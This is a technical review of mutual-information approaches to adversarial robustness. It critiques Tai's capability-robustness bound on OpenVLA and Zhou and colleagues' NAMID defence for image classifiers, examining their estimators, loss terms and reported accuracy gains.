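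Elsewhere Tai states the consequence more carefully, writing that "gains in one term cost either the other term or the slack". The slack is the difference between the two sides of the inequality, so capability or robustness can rise by using up slack without reducing the other. The slack is large on real models. Tai tested OpenVLA-7B on LIBERO, a benchmark of simulated manipulation tasks. At 8/255, capability averaged 6.5 nats and robustness 1.3, while the right-hand side was about 3,927 nats, nearly all of it from I(X;X̃). The inequality held in all 308 tests, but it had to hold because it is proved, and the gap is so wide that even large estimation errors would not have produced an apparent violation.

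Tai acknowledges that the bound is loose and calls it a ceiling guarantee, not a prediction of performance. A second version of the bound replaces the images with the features that the model's image encoder computes from them. This reduces the slack at 8/255 to between 76 and 138 nats, but Tai's estimates of capability are still only a small fraction of that. The estimates of I(X;X̃) and its counterpart for features also use a formula for Gaussian noise that is independent of the input. A PGD perturbation is neither Gaussian nor independent of the input, so the formula does not give a valid upper limit for it, and the true slack may be even larger.

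### What the robustness term measures

Tai describes the leakage term as removing the part of the attacked action Ã that merely copies the perturbation N, but the formula uses the clean action A. The model computes A from the unperturbed image, so A can't contain a copy of the perturbation. To show that the term is needed, Tai constructs a policy that mixes N into A, which the theorem's set-up doesn't allow. Using I(Ã;N) instead would match the description, and the proof would still work because it only requires the term to be non-negative.

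If A is the clean action, using the exact term I(A;N) would also spoil the measure under PGD. Each perturbation is practically unique to its image, so it also determines the clean action. That makes I(A;N) equal to H(A), so robustness could never be above zero, even for a model whose actions never changed under attack. Tai's measurements don't show this because they replace N with the size of its largest pixel change. PGD normally uses the whole budget, so this size is nearly the same for every perturbation, and the measured leakage was less than 0.0001 nats.

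What remains is I(A;Ã), which has the same weakness as the information in the ten-class example. An attack that always turned "left" into "right" would leave it as high as if the actions had not changed. The measurements on one group of tasks show how little it has to do with success:

| Perturbation size | Measured robustness | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 1.26 nats | 5 of 6 |
| 4/255 | 1.35 nats | 4 of 6 |
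| 8/255 | 1.37 nats | 2 of 6 |
| 16/255 | 1.46 nats | 0 of 6 |

Each row has only six runs, but the measured robustness didn't decrease as the robot began to fail. An adversarially trained version of the model scored lower than the undefended one at every perturbation size, and its score at 8/255 was 0.16 nats. Tai also lists the same capability, 7.54 nats, for the undefended model and all four defences, so the comparison provides no evidence of a trade-off.

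Tai's more practical proposal is to use the encoder-specific slack as a diagnostic, which may help to show where a defence acts. For example, JPEG compression of the input changed the encoder's part of the budget by 41 to 101 nats, while adversarial training of the language part changed it by at most 8.7%. Tai also reports that the slack separates clean runs (16 to 23 nats) from attacked runs (78 to 138 nats), but this separation comes from including the encoder's part only for the attacked runs. For one group of tasks, the reported clean figure of 17.9 nats is the expert's entropy of 26.77 minus 7.54 for capability and 1.37 for robustness. Without an attack, X̃ is the same as X, so the missing encoder term should be at its largest.

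In practice, robust models still tend to be less accurate on clean images. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared 186 robust image classifiers with ordinary ones. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the robust models' clean accuracy was on average 7.6 percentage points below that of ordinary networks of the same or a similar design. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the average difference was 17.5 points. The difference varies a lot, and on other benchmarks two robust models beat their matched baselines by about 0.4 points. The most robust CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench classifies 93.68% of clean images correctly, compared with 94.78% for the ordinary network on the same list, but the robust network is also much larger and was trained with the synthetic images.

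## Measuring natural and adversarial information in trained classifiers

Mutual information can't guarantee accuracy under attack, but estimating it might still show what a trained classifier's output depends on. Zhou and colleagues estimated it before designing their defence and used the results to justify the defence. Their estimates are hard to interpret as amounts of information, and other ways of comparing the influence of the image and the perturbation give different results.

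### The proof-of-concept experiment

Zhou and colleagues drew 1,000 random test images from CIFAR-10 and attacked a normally trained ResNet-18, a common 18-layer image network. They used PGD, AutoAttack and FWA, each with different numbers of steps. FWA is based on the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much brightness has to move, and how far, to turn one image into another.

They trained one critic, of the patch-based Deep InfoMax type, on clean images and the logits that the classifier gave for them. They then used this critic to score three kinds of pair:

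- a clean image with the output for that image
- a perturbed image with the output for that image
- a clean image with the output for its perturbed version.

Clean images paired with their own outputs scored highest. Perturbed images paired with their own outputs scored lower, but still well above clean images paired with the outputs for their perturbed versions. Zhou and colleagues concluded that the output for a perturbed image depends on the adversarial pattern, which the clean image lacks. They took this as support for measuring dependence on natural and adversarial patterns separately.

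The absolute values mean little, because Zhou and colleagues shifted the scores to make the lowest one zero before averaging them. Adding the same amount to every score preserves the differences between the averages but not their ratios, so we can't conclude from the experiment that, for example, half of the dependence is adversarial. Some such adjustment is understandable, because mutual information is a property of a whole distribution, but the critic scores one pair at a time, and the score for a badly matched pair can be far below zero.

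The differences are also hard to interpret. The exact gap between the standard and natural information is I(N;Z|X), which is zero for a deterministic attack. Zhou and colleagues' gap could reflect real information from random starts, but it could also come from scoring attacked pairs with a critic trained on clean ones.

A made-up example shows how. Suppose a classifier has ten equally common classes and is right about 90% of clean images, with its errors spread evenly. The critic works out which class an image seems to show and checks whether the prediction matches. Its best score is ln(0.9/0.1), or 2.20, for a match, and −2.20 for a mismatch. Now a deterministic attack makes the classifier answer c + 1 for every image of class c, and 0 for class 9. The perturbations also fool the critic about half of the time, so that it too assigns the image to class c + 1. In nats, the results are:

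| Pair | Share of matches | Estimate | Exact information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean image, its own output | 90% | 1.76 | 2.30 |
| Perturbed image, its own output | 50% | 0.00 | 2.30 |
| Clean image, output for the perturbed image | 0% | −2.20 | 2.30 |

The estimates are in the same order as those of Zhou and colleagues, although the exact information is the same in every row. It is the same because the image determines the prediction in all three cases and the ten predictions are equally common. The assumption that the perturbations partly fool the critic is plausible, because the critic is an ordinary network trained on clean images and perturbations made for one such network often fool another.

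The experiment shows that a critic trained on clean pairs scores the output as a better fit for the perturbed image than for the clean one. But when a classifier labels a cat as a dog, its output will fit the picture of the cat badly whatever caused the mistake. A fairer comparison would train a new critic for each kind of pair. If the gap then disappeared, that would mean it came from the old critic rather than from the classifier.

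### Two estimators, trained in two ways

To use natural and adversarial information in training, Zhou and colleagues needed a separate estimator for each. They wrote the natural estimator as Eₙ and the adversarial one as Eₐ. Both have the network design that Zhu and colleagues used for worst-case information. This time the outputs came from a ResNet-18 that had already gone through adversarial training. With h for this classifier, the initial training objectives were

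natural: maximise Eₙ(h(X))

adversarial: maximise Eₐ(h(X̃))

Zhou and colleagues trained the natural estimator on outputs for clean images and the adversarial estimator on outputs for perturbed ones, then applied each estimator to both groups. As they expected, perturbed images had lower natural scores and higher adversarial scores than clean images. But they called the change "relatively insignificant", too small to represent the difference between the groups well.

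Weak separation is unsurprising with this objective, because each estimator learns to tell matched pairs from shuffled pairs within one group and is not trained to tell the groups apart. Using an adversarially trained classifier probably reduced the contrast further. Such a network resists many attacks, and when an attack fails, its outputs for the clean and perturbed images are similar.

Zhou and colleagues therefore changed the objective so that each estimator raises its score for one group and lowers it for the other:

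natural: maximise Eₙ(h(X′)) − Eₙ(h(X̃′))

adversarial: maximise Eₐ(h(X̃′)) − Eₐ(h(X′))

X′ is the set of images that the classifier labels correctly when clean and wrongly when perturbed, and X̃′ is the set of their perturbed versions. Zhou and colleagues said that selecting these images makes the estimates more accurate, and that the subtraction helps the estimates "adequately represent the inherent difference" between clean and perturbed images.

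They compared the two objectives on CIFAR-10 test images. They trained both versions on selected images only, so the subtraction was the only difference. The version with the subtraction separated clean and perturbed images much more clearly, on both natural and adversarial information. The defence they built on the estimators also performed better with the subtraction.

### Does the adversarial estimator receive the perturbation?

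The objectives show only the classifier's output as the argument of Eₐ, but estimating mutual information requires a second variable. In Zhou and colleagues' notation, this variable is the perturbation N, but they describe the training as using adversarial samples, which would normally mean the whole perturbed image.

The main function in *compute_MI.py*, part of the released scoring code, takes two images. It runs one through the classifier and encodes the output with a small network. Another small network encodes the other image as a grid of patch features, which the function compares with the encoded output. The comments label the images x and x′, but the function accepts any array of the right shape, so the image it compares with the output could be a clean photograph, a perturbed one or the perturbation alone.

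The choice of input changes what the estimator can measure. If it receives the perturbation alone, it estimates adversarial information, but the main benchmarks have not tested such estimators on patterns this faint. If it receives the perturbed image, it estimates the standard mutual information, which also includes dependence on the natural pattern. "Adversarial" would then describe the images used to train the estimator, not the quantity it estimates.

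The code also offers three objectives for the comparison: InfoNCE, Donsker-Varadhan and a family of divergences with Jensen-Shannon as the default. Scores from the default objective are not in nats. For all three, the function blocks gradients through the image it compares with the output, so training can change the score only by changing the networks or the classifier's output.

### A measurement or a detector

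Subtracting one group's score breaks the link between the estimator and mutual information. The Donsker-Varadhan formula works because no critic can push the expression above the true mutual information, so training a critic to raise it brings it closer to that value. The expression has no lower limit, since a critic can make it arbitrarily low by giving high scores to shuffled pairs and low scores to matched ones.

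Take a problem with two equally common classes, and keep only images that the classifier gets right when clean and wrong when perturbed. The prediction then agrees with the class of every clean image and disagrees after every attack. Either way it identifies the class exactly, so the mutual information between class and prediction is ln 2, or 0.69 nats, in both groups. Suppose the critic scores agreement as t and disagreement as 0. The estimates are

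clean: t − ln( (eᵗ + 1)/2 )

perturbed: 0 − ln( (eᵗ + 1)/2 )

and the difference between them is exactly t. With t = 10, the estimate is 0.69 nats for the clean images and −9.31 for the perturbed ones. With t = 20, the clean estimate stays at 0.69 and the other falls to −19.31. The training objective keeps rewarding a larger t, although the true information is the same for both groups and never changes. Only the critic's limited capacity and the end of training stop the score from falling. InfoNCE and the Jensen-Shannon objective have no lower limit either.

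After this training, the estimators are better described as detectors that score how much an output looks like one from the clean group or the perturbed group. Zhou and colleagues judged them by how well they separated the groups, which is what the new objective trains them to do, so the comparison can't show that they measure information more accurately. It does show that the separation carries over to test images. Zhou and colleagues did not test accuracy, which would require data with a known amount of information, like the synthetic benchmarks for other estimators.

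There is still a case for lowering the clean group's score. Zhou and colleagues define the adversarial information of a clean image as the mutual information between the perturbation and the model's output for the image without it. The exact quantity can be just as high for clean images as for perturbed ones, even though the perturbation played no part in producing the clean output, because a perturbation can identify its image, which in turn determines that output. Lowering the clean group's score keeps this indirect link out of the estimate. The result is less faithful to mutual information but closer to what Zhou and colleagues wanted to measure, how much the perturbation contributed to the output.

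Other researchers have explicitly used mutual information for detection. *Detecting Adversarial Examples on Deep Neural Networks With Mutual Information Neural Estimation* notes that a classifier usually amplifies a perturbation from layer to layer, so its high-level features for an image and for the perturbed version end up far apart. Its method trains a separate network, a dual autoencoder, to reconstruct images from compressed codes and from noisy copies of those codes, while also raising global and local estimates of mutual information. This training is meant to give an image and its perturbed version similar codes, even though the classifier's features for them differ.

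A detector of this kind has to withstand an attacker who knows about it and can add its score to the attack's loss, to look for a perturbation that changes the label but keeps the score normal. Mutual information scores offer no special protection, because a neural critic has gradients like any other network. Zhu and colleagues' algorithm for worst-case information runs PGD directly against a critic to lower its estimate. Zhou and colleagues' attacks targeted only the classifier, so a clear separation between clean and perturbed images is little evidence that the detector would work against an attacker who also targeted the estimators.

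### Comparing logit vectors

A simpler way to compare the influence of the image and the perturbation is to give each to the classifier on its own. Zhang, Benz and colleagues did this in *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations* (2020) with VGG19, an image network trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. They computed the Pearson correlation between the 1,000 logits for each part and the logits for the sum of the two. A correlation of 1 means that one set of logits is an increasing linear function of the other, and 0 means that they have no linear relationship.

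To check the method, they added pairs of ordinary photographs. In one case, the logits for the sum had a correlation of 0.88 with those for a photograph of a rabbit and 0.19 with those for the other photograph, and the network gave the sum the same label as the rabbit. They repeated this with 1,000 random pairs. In 445 of them, the network gave the sum the same label as one of the two photographs, and that photograph had the higher correlation 96% of the time. In the other 555, the sum got a label that matched neither photograph, and the two correlations were closer together, averaging 0.63 and 0.33, compared with 0.74 and 0.27 in the 445.

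Random noise had little influence by this measure. The logits for an image and its noisy version had a correlation of 0.91 when the noise was Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.1, on pixel values between 0 and 1. The logits for the noise alone had a low correlation with those for the noisy image.

Universal perturbations, which fool a network on many images, reversed this pattern. Zhang, Benz and colleagues made one that pushes any image towards the class "sea lion". The logits for the image plus the perturbation followed those for the perturbation alone and were almost uncorrelated with the image's logits. The photograph thus affected the output about as little as random noise had, even though a person would see mainly the photograph. A universal perturbation with no target class also outweighed the image, but less strongly.

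Mutual information leads to the opposite conclusion for the same attack, because the adversarial information is zero when every image receives the same perturbation. The correlation can detect a constant pattern's influence because it compares logits across classes for a single input.

For ordinary PGD perturbations, made for one image at a time, the correlations again resembled those for random noise. The logits for the sum correlated only weakly with the perturbation's logits and more strongly with the image's. The network still misclassified the sum. Zhang, Benz and colleagues explained that such a perturbation damages the image's features more than random noise does, and forms features of its own only in combination with that image. This resembles what information theory calls synergy.

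If that is right, an estimator that receives only the perturbation may miss much of its effect. The explanation may still be compatible with the relabelling experiment of Ilyas and colleagues, in which new networks learned to recognise classes from perturbations made one image at a time. Those networks always received the perturbation together with its image, so the useful features could have existed only in the combination of the two.

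The evidence on PGD perturbations is weaker than that on pairs of photographs. Zhang, Benz and colleagues used one randomly chosen image for their main comparisons and put further examples in a supplement. They pointed out that the method assumes independent inputs, whereas a PGD perturbation depends on its image. A perturbation on its own is also unlike the training images, so a weak response to it may not show how the same pattern acts when added to a photograph.

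### Adding noise to feature units

Kim, Lee and Ro (2022), in *Distilling Robust and Non-Robust Features in Adversarial Examples by Information Bottleneck*, looked inside the network instead. They asked which of its internal features can tolerate disturbance, using classifiers that had already gone through adversarial training. Their procedure works on the output of the last convolutional layer, the final stage that still describes separate regions of an image:

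1. Add Gaussian noise to each feature unit, with a separate, adjustable noise level for each.
2. Adjust the noise levels to keep the loss on the correct label low. A penalty based on KL divergence keeps the noisy features similar to the original ones.
3. Call a unit robust if its noise variance ends up above a threshold, set at the largest natural variance of any unit. Call the others non-robust.
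4. Set one group to zero, pass the other through the rest of the network, and record the accuracy.

They chose the groups on clean images, then applied the same division to the perturbed versions. For a VGG-16 network on CIFAR-10, with a budget of 0.03 (about 8/255) in adversarial training, the accuracies were:

| Attack | All units | Robust units only | Non-robust units only |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.73% | 99.87% | 34.82% |
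| One-step | 51.28% | 99.58% | 22.82% |
| PGD | 44.71% | 99.38% | 20.64% |
| CW | 40.32% | 99.85% | 13.66% |

The Carlini-Wagner (CW) attack uses a general optimiser to look for a small perturbation that changes the label. A larger network, WRN-28-10, gave a similar pattern. Its robust units scored 98.66% on clean images and 96.61% under PGD, while its non-robust units fell from 44.67% to 29.44%.

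The figures for the robust units can't reflect an almost perfect defence. On clean images, these units score 20 percentage points higher than the whole network, although they contain only part of its features. This is likely because step 2 uses the correct label to set the noise levels. The choice of units can therefore favour those that support the right answer, and so pass on information about the label. The advantage was even larger on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes. The VGG-16 network classified 33.98% of clean images correctly with all its units and 83.11% with only the robust ones.

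A user who wants to classify a new photograph doesn't have its label and so can't make this selection. The experiment does show that a perturbed image's features still contain a subset that leads to the right answer, if someone who knows the answer picks it. But the accuracy of that subset doesn't measure how much natural information the network normally uses, because the network can't select those units itself.

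### Information in each layer

Another approach is to measure the information in a network's layers as it trains. Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring Adversarial Examples and Adversarial Robustness of Convolutional Neural Networks*, compared normally and adversarially trained networks on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and STL-10, which has larger photographs. They trained each network for 200 passes through the data. They estimated how much information the output of each of five layers shares with the network's input and with the correct label. Each estimate used 5,000 images, either clean or perturbed by PGD.

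Because the exact information in these networks is infinite or constant, the researchers used two methods that blur the outputs. One rounds each value into bins. The other adds Gaussian noise only for the measurement and gives upper and lower bounds on the information. Goldfeld and colleagues had instead made the noise a permanent part of the network.

The trends were similar for clean and perturbed images. In the normally trained CIFAR-10 network, for example, natural and adversarial information both rose in every layer during training, for both sets of images. In the adversarially trained network, the trends varied between layers but were again similar for clean and perturbed images. The type of training made a clearer difference, with the estimates rising later and ending lower in adversarially trained networks.

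To find out what kind of information each network used, Zhang, Qian and colleagues altered the images in two ways after training. They increased the saturation, which pushes pixel values towards 0 or 1 and removes much of the texture. They also cut images into a grid of up to 8 × 8 patches and shuffled the patches, which breaks up shapes.

In the adversarially trained networks, information in the last layer fell as the patches got smaller but only slightly as the saturation increased. In the normally trained networks, saturation reduced the last layer's information about the input more than shuffling did. Zhang, Qian and colleagues concluded that normal training favours texture and adversarial training favours shape. They suggested that adversarial examples may work by adding texture from other classes, since small changes to pixel values can add texture more easily than they can change a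 shape. They acknowledged that the two kinds of damage overlap, because small patches also cut through texture and strong saturation can wipe out shapes. The effect of saturation on the normally trained networks' information about the label was also complicated, because saturation can remove misleading texture that the attacker added but also removes texture that helps to identify the right class.

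Some of the estimates violated the data processing inequality, which says that the exact information about the input can't increase from one layer to the next. Differences between layers may therefore reflect how each method blurs the outputs rather than how much information the layers hold.

Zhang, Qian and colleagues examined this themselves and found that their estimators describe the geometry of the outputs. For N images with outputs t₁ to t_N and noise level σ, the estimated information about the input is

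−(1/N) Σⱼ ln [ (1/N) Σₖ exp( −‖tⱼ − tₖ‖² / (2γσ²) ) ]

where γ is 1 for the upper bound and 4 for the lower. The only thing this formula takes from the network is the distances between outputs. Binning behaves similarly. In one of their examples, five points that fall into two bins, three in one and two in the other, give 0.97 bits, and five points in five separate bins give 2.32 bits. Information about the label also depends on how tightly each class clusters. With three points from one class and two from the other, it is 0.97 bits if each class has its own bin, but only 0.02 bits if the classes spread over the same two bins.

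Lower estimates in adversarially trained networks may therefore mean only that their outputs are closer together. Distance also depends on scale, which can change without affecting a network's predictions. If two equally common outputs are 2σ apart, the upper bound is 0.57 nats. Halving every value in that layer puts them σ apart and lowers the bound to 0.22 nats, but doubling the next layer's weights on those values to compensate leaves every prediction unchanged, on both clean and attacked inputs.

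## Training to raise natural information and lower adversarial information

In natural-adversarial mutual information-based defence (NAMID), Zhou and colleagues add a second loss to adversarial training. This loss is lower when a classifier's outputs for perturbed images score high on the natural estimator and low on the adversarial one. The estimators are closer to detectors of attacked outputs than to measures of information, but training against a detector could still help. On CIFAR-10, the extra loss raised accuracy by 2.4 percentage points against PGD and by a quarter of a point against AutoAttack.

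### The algorithm

NAMID needs two other rounds of training first. The code that Zhou and colleagues released trains one ResNet-18 by standard adversarial training, then trains the two estimators on that network's outputs. From then on the estimators are frozen. For each batch of 1,024 images, a training step for the new classifier, h, goes as follows:

1. Run PGD for ten steps against h to get a perturbed version of each image. With the L∞ budget of 8/255, each step changes a pixel value by up to 2/255.
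2. Run the clean and perturbed versions through h and record the logits.
3. Keep only the images that h labels correctly when clean and wrongly when perturbed.
4. Score the logits for both versions of these images with both estimators.
5. Combine the scores into an information loss, add it to the usual adversarial training loss, and update the weights of h.

The finished classifier doesn't use the estimators, so it is no slower than any other ResNet-18.

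Because of step 3, the information loss ignores every image on which the attack failed. It averages over the flipped images, so each one counts for more when there are fewer of them. If PGD flips 400 images in a batch, each has a weight of 1/400 in the information loss, and if it flips 100, each has a weight of 1/100. MART also gives some images extra weight, but they are the ones the network gets wrong even without an attack.

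### What each term of the loss does

For a flipped image x and its perturbed version x̃, the information loss is the average of

C[ Eₙ(h(x̃)), Eₙ(h(x)) ] + C[ Eₐ(h(x̃)), Eₐ(h(x)) ] + λ · [ Eₐ(h(x̃)) − Eₙ(h(x̃)) ]

where Eₙ is the natural estimator, Eₐ is the adversarial one, and C(a,b) is the absolute value of 1 minus the cosine similarity of a and b. The total loss is

adversarial training loss + α · information loss

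Zhou and colleagues set α = 5 and λ = 0.1, which gives each of the two cosine terms a weight of 5 and the last term a weight of 0.5.

The last term applies the idea directly, since it falls when the output for a perturbed image gets a lower adversarial score or a higher natural score. Zhou and colleagues thought this was not enough, because the term doesn't depend on the scores of the clean image. They added the cosine terms to make the clean and perturbed images agree in their natural scores and in their adversarial scores.

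Cosine similarity compares directions and ignores size. Suppose three clean images have natural scores of 6, 3 and 3, and their perturbed versions have scores of 2, 1 and 1. The cosine similarity is 1 and the loss is 0, although the attack has cut every score by two thirds. If the perturbed scores were 1, 2 and 1, the loss would be 0.17. The cosine terms can therefore restore the relative sizes of the scores but not their overall level, which only the last term affects.

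The cosine similarity of two single numbers is 1 if they have the same sign and −1 if they don't. Its gradient is zero in both cases, so it can't guide training. The formula compares the estimates for one image at a time, so its cosine terms affect training only if each estimate is a list of scores, such as one for each patch, or if the program compares whole batches.

Freezing the estimators also removes a partial safeguard, because a critic that keeps training alongside the network can detect some changes that lower the estimate without lowering the information itself. NAMID's estimators were trained on a different network's outputs, and as h changes, its outputs may become less like the outputs they were trained on. Zhou and colleagues did not train new estimators on the finished classifier, so we don't know whether its natural information rose or its adversarial information fell.

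### White-box results

Zhou and colleagues compared NAMID with standard adversarial training and also added the information loss to TRADES and MART. They tested WMIM too, which raises standard mutual information on perturbed images during adversarial training. All the networks were ResNet-18s. The tables give accuracy in percent, with standard deviations. The attacks include 40-step PGD, AutoAttack, FWA and TI-DIM, which is designed to make perturbations that also fool other networks.

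CIFAR-10:

| Training | Clean | PGD-40 | AutoAttack | FWA | TI-DIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial | 83.39 ± 0.95 | 42.38 ± 0.56 | 39.01 ± 0.51 | 15.44 ± 0.32 | 55.63 ± 0.67 |
| WMIM | 80.32 ± 0.60 | 40.76 ± 0.45 | 36.05 ± 0.57 | 12.14 ± 0.46 | 53.10 ± 0.53 |
| NAMID | 83.41 ± 0.56 | 44.79 ± 0.50 | 39.26 ± 0.56 | 15.67 ± 0.47 | 58.23 ± 0.63 |
| TRADES | 80.70 ± 0.63 | 46.29 ± 0.59 | 42.71 ± 0.49 | 20.54 ± 0.47 | 57.06 ± 0.51 |
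| NAMID with TRADES | 80.67 ± 0.73 | 47.53 ± 0.59 | 43.39 ± 0.83 | 21.17 ± 0.44 | 59.13 ± 0.72 |
| MART | 78.21 ± 0.65 | 50.23 ± 0.70 | 43.96 ± 0.67 | 25.56 ± 0.61 | 58.62 ± 0.65 |
| NAMID with MART | 78.38 ± 0.68 | 51.69 ± 0.51 | 44.42 ± 0.71 | 25.64 ± 0.49 | 61.26 ± 0.67 |

Tiny-ImageNet:

| Training | Clean | PGD-40 | AutoAttack | FWA | TI-DIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial | 48.40 ± 0.68 | 17.35 ± 0.56 | 11.27 ± 0.53 | 10.29 ± 0.47 | 27.84 ± 0.46 |
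| WMIM | 47.43 ± 0.56 | 16.50 ± 0.72 | 9.87 ± 0.57 | 9.25 ± 0.45 | 25.19 ± 0.47 |
| NAMID | 48.41 ± 0.47 | 18.67 ± 0.59 | 12.29 ± 0.43 | 11.32 ± 0.52 | 29.37 ± 0.67 |
| TRADES | 48.25 ± 0.71 | 19.17 ± 0.58 | 12.63 ± 0.51 | 10.67 ± 0.68 | 29.64 ± 0.43 |
| NAMID with TRADES | 48.21 ± 0.54 | 20.12 ± 0.66 | 12.86 ± 0.57 | 14.91 ± 0.41 | 30.81 ± 0.60 |
| MART | 47.83 ± 0.65 | 20.90 ± 0.59 | 15.57 ± 0.52 | 12.95 ± 0.49 | 30.71 ± 0.41 |
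| NAMID with MART | 47.80 ± 0.52 | 21.23 ± 0.49 | 15.83 ± 0.50 | 15.09 ± 0.57 | 31.59 ± 0.63 |

(The paper gives two values for TRADES under AutoAttack on Tiny-ImageNet, 12.36% in the main text and 12.63% in the appendix.)

The 5.69% gain against PGD that Zhou and colleagues report on CIFAR-10 is relative. Accuracy rose by 2.41 points, from 42.38%. Their gains of 2.68% over TRADES and 2.91% over MART are also relative, and equal 1.24 and 1.46 points.

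The AutoAttack gains on CIFAR-10 are 0.25 points over standard adversarial training, 0.68 over TRADES and 0.46 over MART. All three are small compared with the variation between runs. For the first comparison, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 0.76 points, three times the gain. Averaging over several runs would reduce this, but Zhou and colleagues don't give the number of runs. Even with five runs of each method, the standard deviation would be about 0.34 points, still more than the gain. The PGD gain of 2.41 points is much too large for variation between runs to explain.

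NAMID also improved accuracy when networks were trained and tested with an L2 budget of 0.5. Compared with standard adversarial training, it raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 61.69% to 62.38% against PGD, from 30.96% to 34.48% against the Carlini-Wagner attack, and from 29.34% to 32.41% against DDN, an attack that adjusts a perturbation's direction and length separately. On Tiny-ImageNet, the gains against these attacks were 1.3 to 1.9 percentage points.

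### The case for the method

NAMID did better than the matching baseline in all 42 comparisons, which covered seven attacks, two datasets and three training losses. Many of the comparisons involve the same networks, so they aren't all independent, but the six under AutoAttack are suggestive on their own. If the information loss made no difference, all six would favour NAMID only about once in 64 tries. On Tiny-ImageNet, NAMID's gain over standard adversarial training was 1.02 points under AutoAttack, not far below the 1.32 points under PGD.

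The gains came with little change in clean accuracy, which moved by less than 0.4 points in every comparison except two L2 tests, where it rose by 0.47 points with TRADES and 0.71 points with MART. Adding the information loss to TRADES and MART also produced gains, so it provides something that these methods' own ways of using clean images or hard examples don't fully provide.

The scores can be useful for training without being accurate estimates of mutual information. The defence worked better with the estimators trained to separate clean from perturbed outputs, even though these have the weaker connection to mutual information. Everything else in the loss was the same, so what the estimators learn affects how well the defence works.

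### Why the PGD gain is larger

AutoAttack counts an image as correct only if the model classifies it correctly under all four of its attacks. On CIFAR-10, standard adversarial training scored 3.4 points lower against AutoAttack than against PGD-40, and NAMID scored 5.5 points lower. The NAMID network therefore classified at least 5.5% of test images correctly under PGD-40 but not under AutoAttack. Most of the additional images that NAMID classified correctly under PGD-40, compared with standard adversarial training, seem to be in this group.

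One likely reason is that PGD resembles the attack used in training. *One Stone, Two Birds*, a 2025 paper on another type of defence, evaluates adversarially trained networks with AutoAttack because PGD-based tests overestimate the robustness of networks trained on PGD examples. Standard adversarial training has the same advantage, but NAMID makes more use of the PGD examples. It selects the ones that succeeded, and its estimators also learned to recognise outputs produced by attacks.

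The information loss may also cause some gradient obfuscation, which AutoAttack gets around better than PGD does. AutoAttack also includes targeted attacks, which aim at particular wrong classes. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) lists two of these among AutoAttack's four attacks. Zhou and colleagues describe their version as having only one, so the standard set might have given slightly lower figures.

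A large gap between accuracy under PGD and under AutoAttack does not prove that a model has obfuscated gradients. MART has a gap of 6.3 points on CIFAR-10, although its training loss has no information term. On Tiny-ImageNet, most of NAMID's gain over standard adversarial training remains under AutoAttack. Any obfuscation in NAMID is also mild compared with that in defences whose robustness nearly disappears under a better attack. NAMID is still at least as accurate as its baseline under AutoAttack, so the doubt is about the size of its improvement.

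*IB-RAR* (2023) found a similar pattern with a different information penalty. Its method adds an information bottleneck term to adversarial training and normally computes the mutual information on clean images. Computing it on perturbed images instead raised accuracy against PGD or left it about the same, but lowered accuracy against other attacks. Using PGD examples to estimate information may therefore fit a network to PGD in particular.

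### Attacks transferred from another network

Zhou and colleagues also made perturbations against a separate VGG-19 network and tested whether they fooled the ResNet-18s. This is a black-box attack, so obfuscated gradients in the ResNet-18s offer no protection against it. The accuracies on CIFAR-10 were:

| Training | PGD-40 | AutoAttack | FWA | TI-DIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial | 65.88 ± 0.47 | 60.93 ± 0.49 | 56.42 ± 0.50 | 70.17 ± 0.73 |
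| WMIM | 62.79 ± 0.63 | 57.86 ± 0.56 | 53.05 ± 0.86 | 67.41 ± 0.84 |
| NAMID | 69.57 ± 0.72 | 63.72 ± 0.71 | 59.30 ± 0.63 | 72.83 ± 0.81 |

NAMID gained 2.79 points against AutoAttack here, compared with 0.25 when the attack had full access. On Tiny-ImageNet with transferred attacks, it gained about 1.4 to 2.1 points against PGD, AutoAttack and FWA, and 0.1 against TI-DIM.

These results are the best evidence that NAMID does more than hinder PGD's search for perturbations, but the comparison may favour NAMID. Zhou and colleagues trained the VGG-19 by standard adversarial training, the same method as the baseline, so perturbations made for it may transfer better to the baseline than to the NAMID network. An attacker could also train a VGG-19 with NAMID, and the gain would be more convincing if it held against perturbations made for that network.

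### Raising standard information instead

WMIM did worse than standard adversarial training on both datasets, against every attack and on clean images. On CIFAR-10, its accuracy was 3.1 points lower on clean images, 1.6 lower against PGD and 3.0 lower against AutoAttack. Zhou and colleagues took this as support for their argument that raising standard information can strengthen the output's dependence on adversarial patterns.

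Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) found that images sharing more information with a network's internal representation were easier to attack, which fits this explanation. They used this finding to identify hard examples for adversarial training. But they compared images within one network, and raising the information for all images might have a different effect.

The exact quantities support the explanation less well. When the attack is deterministic, standard and natural information are equal, so raising one is the same as raising the other. A random start can make them differ, but then the harm depends on how much information the perturbation adds once the image is known, which nobody measured here. The estimators and losses differ too. NAMID selects images whose predictions the attack flipped, compares them with their clean versions and uses estimators trained to distinguish the two groups.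 A test of the split into natural and adversarial information would keep all of this and replace only the two scores with a single standard one.

WMIM's approach comes from Zhu and colleagues' work on worst-case information, where raising the estimate on perturbed images clearly helped. However, they trained their encoder without labels, and so without label-based adversarial training. When a network already learns from labels, also rewarding it for keeping information about the whole image may make it keep details that don't help with classification.

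### Information or regularisation

Zhou and colleagues tested the information loss without the adversarial information, without the natural information, and with λ set to 0, which leaves only the cosine terms. Each change lowered accuracy against L∞ PGD and FWA, so they concluded that every component helps. They did not test these variants against AutoAttack, where the full loss had gained little accuracy.

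All the variants constrain the outputs for perturbed images, so the ablation doesn't show whether the network relies less on the perturbation or benefits from extra regularisation (any added constraint that keeps training from fitting the data too closely). The estimators act as detectors, so the full loss in effect trains the classifier to produce outputs that look as if they came from clean images. TRADES does something similar without estimators.

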